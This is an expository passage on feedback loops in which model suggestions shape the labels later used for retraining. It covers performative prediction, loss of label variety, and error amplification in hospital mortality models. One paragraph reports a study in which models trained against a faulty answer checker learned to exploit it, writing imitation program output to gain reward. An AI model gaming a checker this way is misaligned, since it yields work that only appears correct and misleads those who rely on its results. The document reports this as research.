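In the labelling loop, the model's predictions influence the outcomes they are supposed to predict. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2021), in *Performative Prediction*, call such predictions *performative*. A bank's default predictions are also performative, because the bank charges more interest when it predicts a high risk of default, which makes default more likely. A prediction can also make the predicted outcome less likely. Fybish and Susnjak (2025), in *When Predictions Shape Reality*, give the example of a hospital that predicts which patients will soon be readmitted and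 prevents some readmissions by giving those patients extra care. The labelling loop is self-fulfilling when annotators follow the model's suggestions and self-negating when they react against them.

Perdomo and colleagues study a developer who repeatedly puts a model into use, collects the resulting data, and fits a new model to them. They call a model *performatively stable* if it is already the best fit to the data that its own use produces, which makes it a fixed point of retraining. They prove that retraining converges on a single stable model, from any start, if

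ε < γ / β

Here ε is the most that the data can shift when the model's parameters change by one unit. The other two quantities describe the loss, the measure of error that training minimizes. A large γ means the loss rises steeply on either side of its minimum, so only a narrow range of parameters fits the data well. A large β means a small change in the data can change the slope of the loss a lot. One round of retraining multiplies the distance between any two models by at most εβ/γ. If that number is below 1, repeated retraining brings all starting models toward the same model.

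For the simple loop with squared error, γ and β are equal and ε is the adoption weight, so the condition becomes *a* < 1. This limits the model's influence, and without some such limit retraining may never settle. In one of the paper's examples, the outcome is 0 when the model predicts one-half or more, and 1 otherwise. The retrained model then alternates between 1 and 0 forever, as it would with annotators who always contradicted it.

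Another of the paper's examples has a fixed point of the same form as *e*/(1 − *a*). A coin has a fixed bias μ, and the forecast adds ε times its own value to that bias. The stable forecast is μ/(1 − ε), so a bias of 0.1 grows to about 0.14 if ε is 0.3. That forecast is correct because it has changed how the coin lands. In labelling, however, a suggestion changes only the label, not whether the retina has a lesion, so a stable model can agree perfectly with its labels and still be wrong.

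Sühr, Samadi and Farronato (2024), in *A Dynamic Model of Performative Human-ML Collaboration*, base their theory on the difference between a model's quality and the quality of the decisions people make with its help. The next model is better if people improve on the current one and worse if they make things worse. Quality stops changing when the two are equal. This may happen at several levels of quality, some much worse than others, and a company that doesn't know the true answers can't tell which one it has reached.

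Sühr and colleagues ran an experiment in which 1,408 participants solved a puzzle with known answers, choosing the most valuable set of items that fits under a weight limit. The control group, which had no suggestions, reached 90.9% of the best possible value. People reached 89.4% with suggestions from a model that averaged 72%, and 92.6% with suggestions from a 92% model. Sühr and colleagues conclude that repeated retraining would settle at about 92%. A model that was 20 points better improved people's results by only about 3 points, so its influence on quality was about 0.16, far below the adoption weights in most labelling experiments. One likely reason is that the screen showed the value of both the suggestion and the person's own solution, which made bad suggestions easy to reject.

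The 92% is an extrapolation from a single round. To save the cost of successive experiments, the researchers trained the models on optimal solutions rather than participants' answers. Their main calculation also assumes each new model reproduces the assisted decisions perfectly. If each retraining lost 3 points instead, a straight line through the same results would put the stable model at about 89%, slightly worse than people working alone.

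### Strong influence and stable signals

The condition of Perdomo and colleagues covers models with limited influence. Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, asks what happens when the influence is strong. In his example, a platform predicts how long people will watch each video and displays the videos with high predictions more prominently, which increases their watch time. The average outcome for a video is

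α × *f\** + β × *fₜ*

where *f\** is a *stable signal* that doesn't depend on the model, such as the video's quality, *fₜ* is the current prediction, and α and β are the strengths of the two influences. (This β is unrelated to the one in the earlier condition.)

The developer fits the next model by minimizing the squared error plus a penalty, δ times the square of the prediction. For a video with average outcome *m*, this means minimizing (*f* − *m*)² + δ*f*², and the minimum is at *f* = *m*/(1 + δ). The update rule is therefore

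*fₜ₊₁* = (α × *f\** + β × *fₜ*) / (1 + δ)

and its fixed point is α × *f\** / (1 + δ − β). Retraining converges on it from every start exactly when β lies between −(1 + δ) and 1 + δ. The simple labelling loop without a learning error is the case where *f\** is the unaided judgment *h*, α is 1 − *a*, β is *a* and δ is 0. The fixed point is then *h* itself.

Developers normally use such penalties, a standard form of *regularization*, to stop a model from fitting chance patterns in its training data. In Hardt's analysis, the penalty instead dampens the feedback. Suppose *f\** and α are both 1 and β is 2. Without a penalty, a model that starts at 0 goes to 1, 3, 7, 15 and keeps growing without limit. With δ = 4, it goes to 0.2, 0.28 and 0.312, and settles at one-third. A large enough penalty can make the model settle for any positive β, provided some stable signal exists.

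The model recovers only a third of the signal's size in this example. Hardt describes the result as "directional, not absolute", meaning that retraining preserves how the signal ranks the items but not its level. Suppose annotators would score three answers +3, +1 and −2, with 0 as neutral, and the model scores them +1, +0.33 and −0.67. The ranking is the same, but a developer who rejects every answer below −1 would now accept the third. She can undo the shrinkage if she knows β, which she can estimate from two successive updates.

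When only the ranking matters, the developer can instead rescale the predictions to a fixed overall size after each round. Hardt proves that this recovers the signal's direction however strong the positive influence is, unless the model starts in exactly the opposite direction. Convergence slows as the influence grows.

Even the ranking is guaranteed to be preserved only if the model's influence is the same for every item. Suppose annotators would score answer A +3 and answer B +2, but they adopt the model's score with a weight of 0.9 for A and 0.2 for B. Without a penalty or a learning error, retraining brings both answers to the annotators' own scores. With a penalty of δ = 0.5, Hardt's formula for varying influence gives 0.5 for A and about 1.2 for B, which reverses their order, because the penalty shrinks scores most where the human share of the label is smallest. Many labelling loops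 would converge without a penalty anyway, since β is never above 1 when the label lies between the annotator's judgment and the model's suggestion.

### What the convergence results assume

Hardt's conclusion sounds more reassuring than the table above. He writes that if a click depends 90% on the platform's ranking and 10% on an item's quality, retraining eventually settles on quality. In the simple loop this is *a* = 0.9, where a learning error of 3 points becomes a gap of 30. The two results are compatible because Hardt's analysis includes no systematic learning error. Such an error would count as part of the stable signal, since it returns every round regardless of what the current model predicts. At *a* = 0.9, the part of the update that doesn't depend on the model is 0.1 × *h* + *e*, so a point of learning error has ten times the effect of a point of human judgment, and a penalty can't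 separate the two because it shrinks both.

How much of this gap appears in practice depends on whether the developer keeps old labels. Hardt considers language models trained on a mix of human text and earlier models' output. If 10% of each round's data is human text and the developer trains only on the latest round, the initial error halves in about seven rounds. If the developer keeps all earlier data, the error after *t* rounds falls only in proportion to *t* to the power −0.1, so halving it can take more than a thousand rounds.

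That slowness helps a project whose first labels are unaided. The Seoul hospital and the *ImageInWords* team both retrained on everything labelled so far. Suppose the simple loop has *a* = 0.9 and a learning error of 3 points, and every batch, including the unaided first one, is the same size. After eight rounds of assisted labelling, the gap has grown from 3 points to about 18 if the developer trains only on the newest batch, but to less than 8 if she trains on all of them. The gap eventually reaches 30 either way, but a project that keeps every batch would end long before then.

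The results also require annotators to have a stable preference of their own. Random inconsistency averages out over many labels. But if annotators can't judge an item, perhaps because both answers use mathematics they don't follow, their unaided choices may split 50–50. There is then no human signal to recover, and learning error alone determines which answer the model comes to prefer. If unaided annotators consistently overrate long answers, retraining will recover that bias too.

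*Partially Performative Prediction* (Lee and Zrnic, 2026) examines retraining when the outside signal moves. In its setup, a share *s* of each round's data, the outside data, doesn't respond to the model, as would be true of blind labels. The condition of Perdomo and colleagues then relaxes to ε < γ/((1 − *s*)β), so retraining can tolerate more influence in the rest of the data. But in simulations based on the credit records of 30,000 people, a larger outside share helped the retrained models only when the outside data came from a fixed source. When the source changed at random every round, a larger share made the models perform worse relative to the stable point, which kept moving.

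Reliance also has to stay reasonably constant. Hardt proves that retraining forgets its starting point even if the model's influence varies from round to round, as long as that influence stays below a fixed limit, which must be less than 1 for the simple loop. But when the influence varies, the models may follow a moving target instead of settling, and if the adoption weight rises toward 1, the guarantee no longer holds.

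## How labels become more uniform

The simple loop tracks an average, such as how often the longer answer wins, and shows the annotator the model's estimate of it. Labelling software usually shows only the most likely label instead. If a model assigns a 67% probability to "nurse" and 33% to "doctor" for a photograph, the annotator sees only "nurse". The software makes the same suggestion for every similar photograph, so it never suggests "doctor" for any of them.

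### Picking the likeliest label

Taori and Hashimoto (2023), in *Data Feedback Loops*, illustrate the effect with photographs of female healthcare workers that contain no clue about whether the woman is a doctor or a nurse. In their example dataset, two thirds of the photographs are labeled "nurse". A model that always picks the most likely label will call every new photograph "nurse", so adding one batch as large as the original dataset raises the nurse share from 67% to 83%. A model that samples its labels, answering "nurse" at random two thirds of the time, keeps the share at 67%.

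If the original proportions are accurate, the most likely label is right for 67% of these photographs, while a sampled label is right for only 56%. A developer who checks labels one at a time will therefore prefer the most likely label, and will notice the loss of variety only by looking at the dataset as a whole.

Fewer "doctor" labels are lost if annotators don't always copy the model. Suppose each annotator copies "nurse" with probability *a* and otherwise labels as before. The share of "doctor" labels falls from 33% to (1 − *a*) × 33%, or about 17% if *a* is 0.5. It then stays there, because the model was already suggesting "nurse" for every photograph. A majority vote among five annotators removes more "doctor" labels, leaving them on 21% of the photographs without suggestions and on less than 4% with them.

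The labels would also look more reliable. Two unaided annotators would agree on 56% of these photographs, and two who had seen the suggestions would agree on 72%, although the suggestions contain no information about any particular woman. Researchers often treat agreement between annotators as a sign of quality, but Schroeder and colleagues warn that showing everyone the same suggestions raises agreement automatically, so higher agreement means better labels only if the model's judgment is better than the annotators'. Labels can also become more uniform without rare labels becoming rarer. In their experiment, suggestions made the rarest motive for vaccination almost five times as common.

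### A limit on the drift

Taori and Hashimoto study a loop with three steps:

1. People label *n₀* examples, and the developer trains a first model on them.
2. In each round, people label *m* new examples without help, and the current model labels *k* others.
3. The developer adds both batches to all the earlier data and trains the next model on the total.

Whether this loop drifts depends on how well a model reproduces the proportions in its training data. This can be measured with a statistic such as the share of photographs labelled "nurse". A learning algorithm is *uniformly faithful* with error δ if the statistic for the trained model's labels differs from the statistic for its training labels by at most δ, on average over training runs. "Uniformly" means that this must hold whatever labels the examples carry. A perfect sampler has a δ of zero. If 51% of the indistinguishable photographs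 are labelled "nurse", an algorithm that always picks the most likely label produces a model that labels all of them "nurse", so its δ is nearly 50 percentage points.

Taori and Hashimoto prove that the model's statistic never strays from the human one by more than

(*m* + *k*)/*m* × δ

where δ is the error at the initial dataset size. The proof requires that the error not grow as the dataset does.

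This is the fixed point from the simple loop in another form. Let *a* be the model's share of the new labels, *k*/(*m* + *k*). Then 1 − *a* is *m*/(*m* + *k*), and *e*/(1 − *a*) becomes *e* × (*m* + *k*)/*m*, where *e* is now the faithfulness error instead of the learning error. In this loop, *a* is the share of labels that nobody reviews, while in the assisted loop it is how far each annotator moves toward the suggestion. Both affect an average in the same way.

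### Dogs, cooks and quotation marks

Taori and Hashimoto ran the loop on three tasks. The upper bound on the error is twice the initial error when the model supplies half of the new labels, and five times the initial error when it supplies 80%.

The image classification experiment used CIFAR-5m, a set of synthetic pictures in ten categories, adjusted so that half the pictures were dogs. The dataset started with 50,000 images and grew by 5,000 a round for 90 rounds. The share of images the model labeled as dogs rose by only 0.8 percentage points when the model supplied 80% of the new labels, and by 0.3 points when it supplied 50%. Accuracy improved by 1.6 and 2.4 points respectively, because the dataset had grown tenfold.

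The loop stayed stable even though the classifier always picks the most likely label. Taori and Hashimoto explain this with *distributional generalization*, the conjecture that a network fitting its training data almost perfectly tends to reproduce the label proportions among images it can't tell apart. It is as if the network had memorized individual images and gave each new image the label of the one it most resembles. If a third of the memorized images are labeled "doctor", about a third of the new ones will be too.

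The second task was visual role labelling, in which a model names the activity in a photograph and identifies who is doing it. Among activities in which the dataset showed mostly women, 70% of the human labels were female, but the first model already predicted female 90% of the time. After 16 rounds, that share was 97% when the model supplied 80% of the labels and 95% when it supplied 50%. The bound was useless here, since adding even twice the initial error of 20 points to the original 70% gives more than 100%. Most of the distortion came from the first round of training, and feedback added the last 5 to 7 points. Among activities that showed mostly men, the female share fell from 31% in the human labels to below 10%. A developer who checked only the overall balance of men and women could have missed both changes.

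For the third task, GPT-2 small, an early language model, completed sentences from a dataset of toxic and harmless text. One version used *beam search*, which looks for the most likely whole sentence. The other used *nucleus sampling*, which draws each word at random from the most probable candidates. Both loops used 80% model text. The researchers counted quotation marks because the model's repetitive passages were often full of them. Human completions contained an average of 0.1. With nucleus sampling the average rose from 0.4 to 0.6, and with beam search it rose from 2.5 to 5.7, which exceeded the bound. The researchers had estimated δ from the first model alone, and beam search meets neither of the conditions that would keep δ small.

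The human text was toxic 23% of the time, and the text from both first models was toxic 14.5% of the time. As the loop continued, the rate stayed at 14.5% with nucleus sampling but fell to 11.5% with beam search, where the loop again exaggerated the first model's departure from the human data. Most people would consider this change an improvement.

To test their explanation, Taori and Hashimoto overfitted the beam-search model, training it for five times as many steps so that it nearly memorized its data. The final count of quotation marks dropped from 5.7 to 0.8. But the text became less coherent, and 25% of its five-word sequences came straight from the training data, up from 11%.

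Sampling may protect less against uniform labels with today's chatbots, because training has already narrowed their output. *Towards Physical Intuitions for Alignment Dynamics* (2026) cites a measurement of about 12 plausible next steps in a text for base models and about 1.2 for aligned ones. With so few options, a sampled answer will usually be the most likely one. Sampling also preserves the proportions of human labels only if the model's probabilities match them. *Beyond Hard Labels* (2026) reports that research has found only partial agreement between models' label distributions and human disagreement.

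### Noise and real disagreement

Losing variety in labels does no harm if the variety was only noise. Suppose 60% of annotators label an item A and 40% label it B. Each annotator might be torn and choose A 60% of the time, or 60% might always prefer A and the other 40% always prefer B. One round of labels looks the same either way, but having the same annotators label the item again would show the difference. Torn annotators would repeat their first choice only 52% of the time, while settled annotators would always repeat it. A vote or shared suggestion that turns every label into A removes random variation if the annotators are torn, but overrules 40% of them if they are settled.

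Real annotators probably fall somewhere between guessing and having settled opinions. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, people repeated their choices 68% of the time, which is more often than if they were purely guessing but less often than if their opinions were settled.

Voting helps when a question has a fairly clear answer. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026), language models agreed more with the majority vote of three human coders than with the coders individually. The difference was 0.08 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The paper attributes part of the models' disagreement with individual coders to variation between those coders. Some of that variation may not be noise, since outvoting a consistent minority would also raise agreement. *Wisdom of the LLM Crowd* (2026), which studied election-related social media posts,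 found that majority votes among models matched majority votes among people well for clearly defined categories and less well for nuanced ones such as satire.

Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo (2026), in *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values*, looked for signs of real disagreement in HateXplain, a set of about 20,000 posts, each labelled hateful, offensive or normal by three crowd workers. The workers disagreed on almost half the posts, and many of the disputes were about whether a post was hateful or offensive. The workers also highlighted the words behind their decisions. On these disputed posts, pairs of workers who chose different labels highlighted the same words about as much as pairs who chose the same label. They had apparently read the post in the same way but drawn the line between labels in different places. With only three workers per post, the researchers can't tell whether the differences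 reflect culture or personal habit, or rule out that some workers made mistakes.

A classifier trained on the majority labels matched the majority on 80% of the undisputed posts and 58% of the disputed ones. Training on the vote shares instead did not improve these results, and Muhumuza and colleagues conclude that the remedy must be a change in how people collect the labels. Their test can't fully support that conclusion because it scored every model against the majority label, so a model that had learned the minority's view would have been marked wrong for predicting it. Training on vote shares did lower the classifier's confidence in its errors on the hateful-or-offensive posts from 0.71 to 0.65, so it preserved some information about the dispute.

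The lost views can also belong to particular demographic groups. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) inferred the rules that annotators seemed to follow when judging whether content was safe. For most groups, it found rules for content that the group considered unsafe but the majority had labelled safe. A model trained on majority labels would not learn these rules.

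### Preferences that a single score can't record

In the bread example, preferring two sentences to nine causes may be a matter of taste. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examined two preference datasets with several annotators per pair and found real conflict in 39% of the pairs in one and 24% in the other. In a sample of the conflicts analysed by hand, length was a factor in about 40%, while errors in the answers were a factor in only 14% and 24% in the two datasets. For example, when a user asked whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift, annotators split between a 356-word answer and a 53-word one.

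Majority voting discards disagreement among annotators, just as picking the most likely label discards a model's less likely ones. If 60% of annotators prefer the short answer, the training data records only that it won. A standard reward model gives each answer one score and converts the difference between two scores into a probability that the first answer wins. Training on majority labels pushes the short answer's probability toward 100%, while training on every annotator's label pushes it toward 60%. Training on every label still loses information, because equal scores can mean either that people are sharply divided or that they have no preference.

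Zhang, Wang and colleagues trained reward models both ways and found that they favoured one answer about as strongly on contested pairs as on agreed ones. Using every label made the models less decisive overall but did not teach them which pairs were contested. Reward models that predicted a spread of scores were better at identifying contested pairs. One of the datasets, HelpSteer2, was originally released without its most contested pairs, so developers who used that version could not learn from them.

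In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected 25 human ratings for each of 750 answers to open-ended requests. Scores from reward models and judge models correlated less with the average human rating where people disagreed, and also where answers were of similar quality. The second result is weaker evidence than it seems, because the average ratings of such answers vary little, so the correlation would fall for almost any scorer.

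Asking people to choose one best answer can make them appear to disagree when they don't. In *Hidden Consensus* (Chua, Lee and colleagues, 2026), 20 Malaysian participants judged answers to 107 prompts. Three people judged each prompt, marking each of three answers as acceptable or not. A question about the year of the country's independence, for example, can reasonably be answered with 1957, when Malaya became independent, or 1963, when Malaysia was formed. For 79% of the prompts, a majority accepted at least two answers, and a single-winner label would discard all but one.

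That figure doesn't establish that the answers reflected different cultural viewpoints. Participants accepted 65% of all answers, and random acceptance at that rate would have produced the same pattern in about 80% of prompts. But the study shows how a labelling rule can create a preference that participants did not have. They accepted answers in position B slightly more often than those in position A (220 times against 212), yet A won 57 prompts and B won 36, probably because the tie-breaking rule favoured A. A reward model trained on the winners would learn to prefer A.

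### When all the answers are alike

Annotators can contribute their judgment only by choosing among the answers they see. If the model that writes those answers has stopped producing a certain kind, annotators cannot choose it, even with an adoption weight of zero. The simple loop omits this limit because it assumes people can always express their unaided judgment.

For *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) asked 15,000 people in five countries to choose among answers written to express different values, and had 21 language models answer the same everyday prompts. In English, the models' answers covered only 41% of the preferences people expressed. At least one of four answers sampled from a single model reflected traditional values 15% of the time, and at least one emphasized economic and physical security 30% of the time. A judge model made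 these classifications and was 80–91% accurate on answers whose values the researchers knew. The models could evidently write the missing answers, because when the researchers asked a model for four answers representing "diverse values", traditional values appeared 60% of the time and security 53%.

Using several models may not add much variety. Jiang and colleagues sampled 50 answers from each of 25 models to each of 100 open-ended requests and scored how similar the answers were in meaning, with a maximum score of 1. Answers from the same model had an average similarity above 0.8 in 79% of cases, and answers from different models had an average similarity between 0.71 and 0.82. When asked for a metaphor about time, most models compared it to a river.

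In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) argue that these scores exaggerate the effect. A metaphor of time as a river and one of time as a thief score about 0.7 because both are short answers to the same request. Pairs with different ideas scored above 0.8 in 20–32% of cases, and the pairs in the original study did so two to three times as often. Some excess similarity therefore remains, but much less than the original comparison with unrelated requests suggested. Schaeffer and colleagues also found the river metaphor in 80.5% of the answers from 15 newer models.

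People might choose the river nearly as often, since it is one of the oldest metaphors for time, but neither team has a human sample for comparison. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect one from crowd workers but gave up because they suspected language models had written most of the submissions.

Human preferences may also push the loop toward familiar answers. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) describes earlier evidence that annotators favour text to which base models assign high probability, even when choosing between equally correct answers. A reward model that learned people's preferences perfectly could still reproduce this bias, just as it could reproduce a human bias toward long answers. The same paper also finds that some models produce more varied output than the human text they are meant to imitate, so the result isn't always uniformity.

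A model's habits can also come from a small part of its training data. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) recounts how Hamilton and Mimno traced one model's recurring "Elias" and lighthouse stories to 3,053 stories used in the later stages of its training. If annotators then compare two lighthouse stories, their choice can improve the next model's lighthouse stories, but the developer can't learn from it whether the annotators would have preferred a different setting.

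## How a model's mistakes become its later training labels

Two datasets with the same number of wrong labels can harm the next model to very different degrees. Suppose 50 of 1,000 retinal photographs show a harmless reflection that looks like a lesion. An annotator who mislabels 5% of the photographs at random will mark two or three of the reflections as lesions, and a model trained on her labels will still learn from the other 47 or so that reflections are harmless. A model that marks every reflection as a lesion and makes no other mistakes also has a 5% error rate, but a model trained on its labels will learn that reflections are lesions.

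### Errors that follow a pattern

*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of automatic answer checkers, calls an error *random* if its probability depends only on whether the answer is right, and *systematic* if it also depends on some other property of the answer, such as its format or a keyword. A model can learn to trigger or avoid systematic errors, but not random ones.

*Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023) compared classifiers' mistakes with random ones, using labels of equal accuracy. Simple classifiers labelled science questions, and a second classifier learned from their labels. It had access to every feature they used, so it could copy their mistakes exactly. It was hardly more accurate than they were, and it matched their labels more often than those labels were right. The researchers then randomly flipped enough correct labels to reach the same accuracy. A classifier trained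 on these labels became much more accurate than the labels themselves.

In *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need* (2026), Khan and Misri, at Intel, trained a small model for a more practical task, choosing among named options such as the department that should handle a customer's message. Replacing 20% of the training labels with random wrong options lowered its accuracy by 3.4 points. Replacing 20% with the option the model most easily confused with the right one lowered it by 7.4 points, because "the corrupted rows agree with each other". Each figure comes from a single run, and the researchers used the test data to find the confusable options, which may exaggerate the difference. They also had a second language model label the test items. In 16 of the 33 multiple-choice disagreements, it picked the confusable option, so real model errors may well follow this pattern,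 although some matches would occur by chance.

Whether a checker accepts wrong answers or rejects correct ones can matter as much as the pattern of its errors. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained language models on arithmetic problems and planted faults in the checker that rewarded correct answers. Moderate random errors only slowed learning, as did a fault that rejected correct answers in one format, because the models learned to avoid that format. A fault that accepted any answer containing the word "Certainly" made accuracy level off early. When the word was "python", accuracy fell to almost zero because the models learned to write imitation program output ending in an arbitrary number.

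Even random label errors can prevent a model from learning if too few correct labels remain. Egashira and colleagues cite an experiment in which randomizing the reference answers prevented any learning, while replacing them with another model's wrong answers only reduced the gains.

### False alarms in intensive care

In *Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare*, Adam, Chang and colleagues (2020) followed a model's errors through repeated retraining. They used records of 31,269 intensive-care stays at a Boston hospital between 1996 and 2019, and trained models to predict from vital signs and laboratory results which patients would die. About 10% of the patients died.

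One danger is that a model wrongly predicts a patient's death, the doctors switch from treatment to palliative care, and the patient dies. The hospital's records then show a death, as the model predicted. The opposite mistake doesn't change the label in this scenario, because a patient whose death the model fails to predict receives treatment and dies anyway.

The simulation adds new patients in batches. When the model predicts death for a patient who survived, the simulation changes the record to a death with probability γ, which represents the clinicians' trust in the model. The researchers then update the model on the altered records and reset its alarm threshold so that the *false positive rate*, the share of survivors who trigger an alarm, is 20% according to those records. They measure the actual false positive rate on separate patients with unaltered records.

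At full trust, the false positive rate kept growing with the number of updates. Resetting the threshold doesn't prevent this, as a simplified calculation shows. Suppose 900 new patients would survive, and the model raises false alarms for 180 of them, or 20%. At full trust, the records list all 180 as deaths, which leaves 720 recorded survivors. If the next model ranks patients in the same order and the developer uses only the newest records, she will keep the recorded rate at 20% by setting the threshold so that 144 of the 720 trigger an alarm. The original 180 still trigger alarms, but the records no longer count them as false. The real false positive rate is now 324 out of 900, or 36%. After another round, it is 49%.

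At lower levels of trust, the same assumptions give

next rate = 20% + 0.8 × γ × current rate

This has the form of the simple labelling loop, with 0.8γ as the adoption weight. The rate approaches 100% if γ is 1, 71% if γ is 0.9, and 33% if γ is 0.5. In the full simulation, trust levels from 50% to 90% also slowed the growth considerably. Varying the clinicians' own false positive rate between 1% and 20% made little difference.

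Adam and colleagues also simulated clinicians who trusted the model less as its false positive rate rose. They measured that rate on the original training records because the newer ones were unreliable. Adjusting trust this way limited the feedback loop for gradient-boosted trees but not for a random forest. The forest's alarm threshold rose with each update, so it raised fewer false alarms on the original records and the simulated clinicians trusted it more. A check on old, clean records can therefore make a model seem to perform better on new patients than it does.

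The false positive rate also depended on how the researchers updated the model. It rose fastest when they adjusted the model slightly after each batch using only that batch, and least when they used all the data so far, including the original records. Fully refitting the model to the past year's records alone was one of the worst methods, although earlier research on the same hospital had found it the best way to keep up with a new record-keeping system. Recent data are usually the most relevant, but in this loop they are also the data the model has influenced most.

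Starting with many clean records gives some protection. In one test, the false positive rate of boosted trees first trained on 100 patients rose from 20% to 46% after 30 new patients. When the trees started with 1,000 patients, the rate was still 19% after 20 new ones.

### Why the usual score missed the problem

Researchers often evaluate such models by *AUC* (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that the model gives a higher risk score to a randomly chosen patient who dies than to one who survives. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so raising every patient's score by the same amount doesn't change it, even if many more patients then cross the alarm threshold.

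In the simulation, the AUC of a logistic regression, a simple model that adds up weighted measurements, stayed stable while its false positive rate kept rising. In the simplified calculation above, the patients' ranking never changes, so AUC would be the same at a false positive rate of 49% as at 20%. Doctors would notice a large difference between those two rates, because they respond to alarms rather than rankings.

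For random forests, the damage did show up in AUC. Without feedback, forests updated every year did much better than one trained only on records from 1996 and 1997. With feedback, the old forest did better than the updated ones. Its training data predated two decades of changes in patients and medical practice, but its labels contained no false deaths. A random forest can fit more complicated patterns than a logistic regression, so the updated forests had probably learned to recognize the kinds of survivor that earlier versions had flagged, and ranked them too high.

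### Thresholds, capacity and update frequency

The same team later examined which design choices make this worse, in *Error Amplification When Updating Deployed Machine Learning Models* (Adam, Chang and colleagues, 2022). Most experiments assumed full trust, and most used neural networks of different sizes on the intensive-care records.

One choice is where to set the alarm threshold. Setting it to maximize the F1 score gave a false positive rate of 19%. The researchers proposed simulating several rounds of updates and choosing the threshold with the best average performance. A version that needs less computation picks the threshold with the fewest false alarms among those doctors would accept, which gave a false positive rate of 9%. The model using this threshold had a lower F1 score at first, but its AUC was better on average after 2002. In the larger of the two networks tested, its F1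 score also eventually became higher.

The safe false positive rate depends on the task. When a model predicts death, a 1% rate corrupts almost 1% of all labels if 99% of patients survive, but only one label in 10,000 if 1% survive.

Larger networks deteriorated faster when the initial false positive rate was 20%, but network size had no clear effect when the rate was 10%. Without feedback, the largest network eventually did better than logistic regression, so a developer who tested only on clean data would choose the model that deteriorates most under feedback. Standard forms of regularization substantially reduced this deterioration.

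This only seems to conflict with Taori and Hashimoto's results, because memorization preserves whatever is in the labels. In their experiments, a network that nearly memorized its training data kept the loop stable, and memorization helped it keep the proportions of the human labels. The model in the hospital simulation preserves the old false alarms, while the threshold adds new ones every round.

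Frequent retraining did no measurable extra harm if the developer kept all the earlier data. Final performance was about the same whether she retrained after every 500 records or every 2,500. When she kept only a sliding window of recent records, frequent retraining was significantly worse, and the difference appeared once the window had moved past the original clean data.

### Two ways to halve the errors

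One of the 2022 experiments bears directly on human review. It compared two models. The first had a false positive rate of 20%, and the simulation corrected half of its errors at random. The second was stricter, with a false positive rate of 10% and no corrections. Both put about the same number of wrong labels into the first update, but the model with random corrections performed considerably better over the years.

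The two models leave different errors in the records. The first model raises false alarms for 180 of the 900 survivors, and after the corrections the records list 90 of them as deaths and 90 as survivors. These two groups look alike, so the next model's training data contains as much evidence that such patients survive as that they die. The stricter model raises false alarms only for the 90 survivors who look most likely to die, and the records list all of them as deaths, so nothing in the new data contradicts the mistake.

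This suggests that annotators who catch half of a model's mistakes, across all kinds of item, may help a labelling project more than a better model whose suggestions nobody questions. But annotators catch obvious mistakes more often than plausible ones. If every annotator misses the same plausible mistakes, those items receive no corrections, and the outcome will be closer to that of the stricter model.

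These results come from simulations in which the researchers decided which records to change, and no clinician saw a prediction. Real doctors would ignore some alarms, and not every patient in palliative care would die. A hospital can't easily check the size of the effect before deployment either, because the usual precaution is a silent trial, in which staff never see the model's predictions and so the predictions can't alter any records.

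A wrong suggestion becomes a wrong label as soon as an annotator confirms it. But it would be extreme to assume that most annotators trust the suggestions completely.

### Correct warnings that prevent the outcome

A model's correct predictions can also corrupt its training data. If doctors act on a correct warning in time to prevent harm, the records show no harm, so the warning looks like a false alarm. A model retrained on those records will underestimate the danger for similar patients. False alarms that come true push the model toward predicting more deaths, while averted outcomes push it toward predicting fewer. Adam and colleagues exclude averted outcomes from their definition of error amplification because these cases require different remedies.

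Evidence on this second effect comes from St. Michael's Hospital in Toronto, which has used a model called CHARTwatch since 2020 to predict which patients on its medical wards will deteriorate. To help decide whether to retrain the model, Colacci, Adam and colleagues surveyed clinicians about 100 consecutive alerts and reviewed the patients' charts (*Change in machine learning model performance upon retraining after deployment*). The clinicians disagreed with 34 of the alerts, and whether they agreed with an alert was associated with what they did next.

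Colacci and colleagues then modelled retraining with a range of values based on these observations. In the scenario closest to the hospital's experience, an alert had a 10% chance of saving the patient. They concluded that each retraining would change AUC by less than 2%, but that the changes would add up over time. The study used clinicians' real responses but only simulated the retraining. The result suggests that one careful update would do CHARTwatch little harm, but we can infer much less from it about a model that a hospital retrains every month for years.

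Averted outcomes can also distort the testing of new models. In *The early warning paradox*, Logan Ellis, Palmer and colleagues (2025) used data from King's College Hospital in London to show that ignoring a hospital's existing warning system when testing a new one can lead to paradoxical results. For example, if the old system prompts staff to save a patient, a new model that predicts the same emergency is penalized for a false alarm.

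Labelling projects resemble the false-alarm simulations more than the Toronto study, because a label doesn't change the thing it describes. The Toronto study does, however, have better evidence of how people respond.

### When people review only the doubtful cases

Many projects save money by accepting a model's confident suggestions and sending the rest to people. *Double Triangle Annotation* (2026) calls this the dominant way of combining human and model labels, and cites an earlier report that the method cut costs by 50–96%. The accepted suggestions have an adoption weight of 1, so the assumption of full trust is realistic here.

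The number of mistakes that escape review depends on how well a model's confidence tracks its accuracy. Ibrahim and Zaki (2026), in *Evaluating Decision Models for Text Annotation in Computational Social Science*, tested Jev, a commercial model that picks from a list of labels and gives a confidence score. On the median task, its confidence was at least 0.9 for 38% of items, and the median accuracy of those labels was 81.5%. On one task, classifying empathy in peer-support conversations, Jev was that confident about 78% of the items and wrong on 62% of those. A project that reviewed only the remaining items would leave unreviewed mistakes in almost half of its labels.

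Other models did better but would leave more items for people to review. On the median task, Claude Fable 5.1 was right on 95% of the items for which it reported a confidence of at least 0.9, but these were only 19% of the total, so people would have to review most of the data. GPT-5.6 Sol was that confident about 76% of the items and was right on 74% of those. Many of the tasks involve contested judgments and have only one reference label per item, so some of these errors may be reasonable disagreements.

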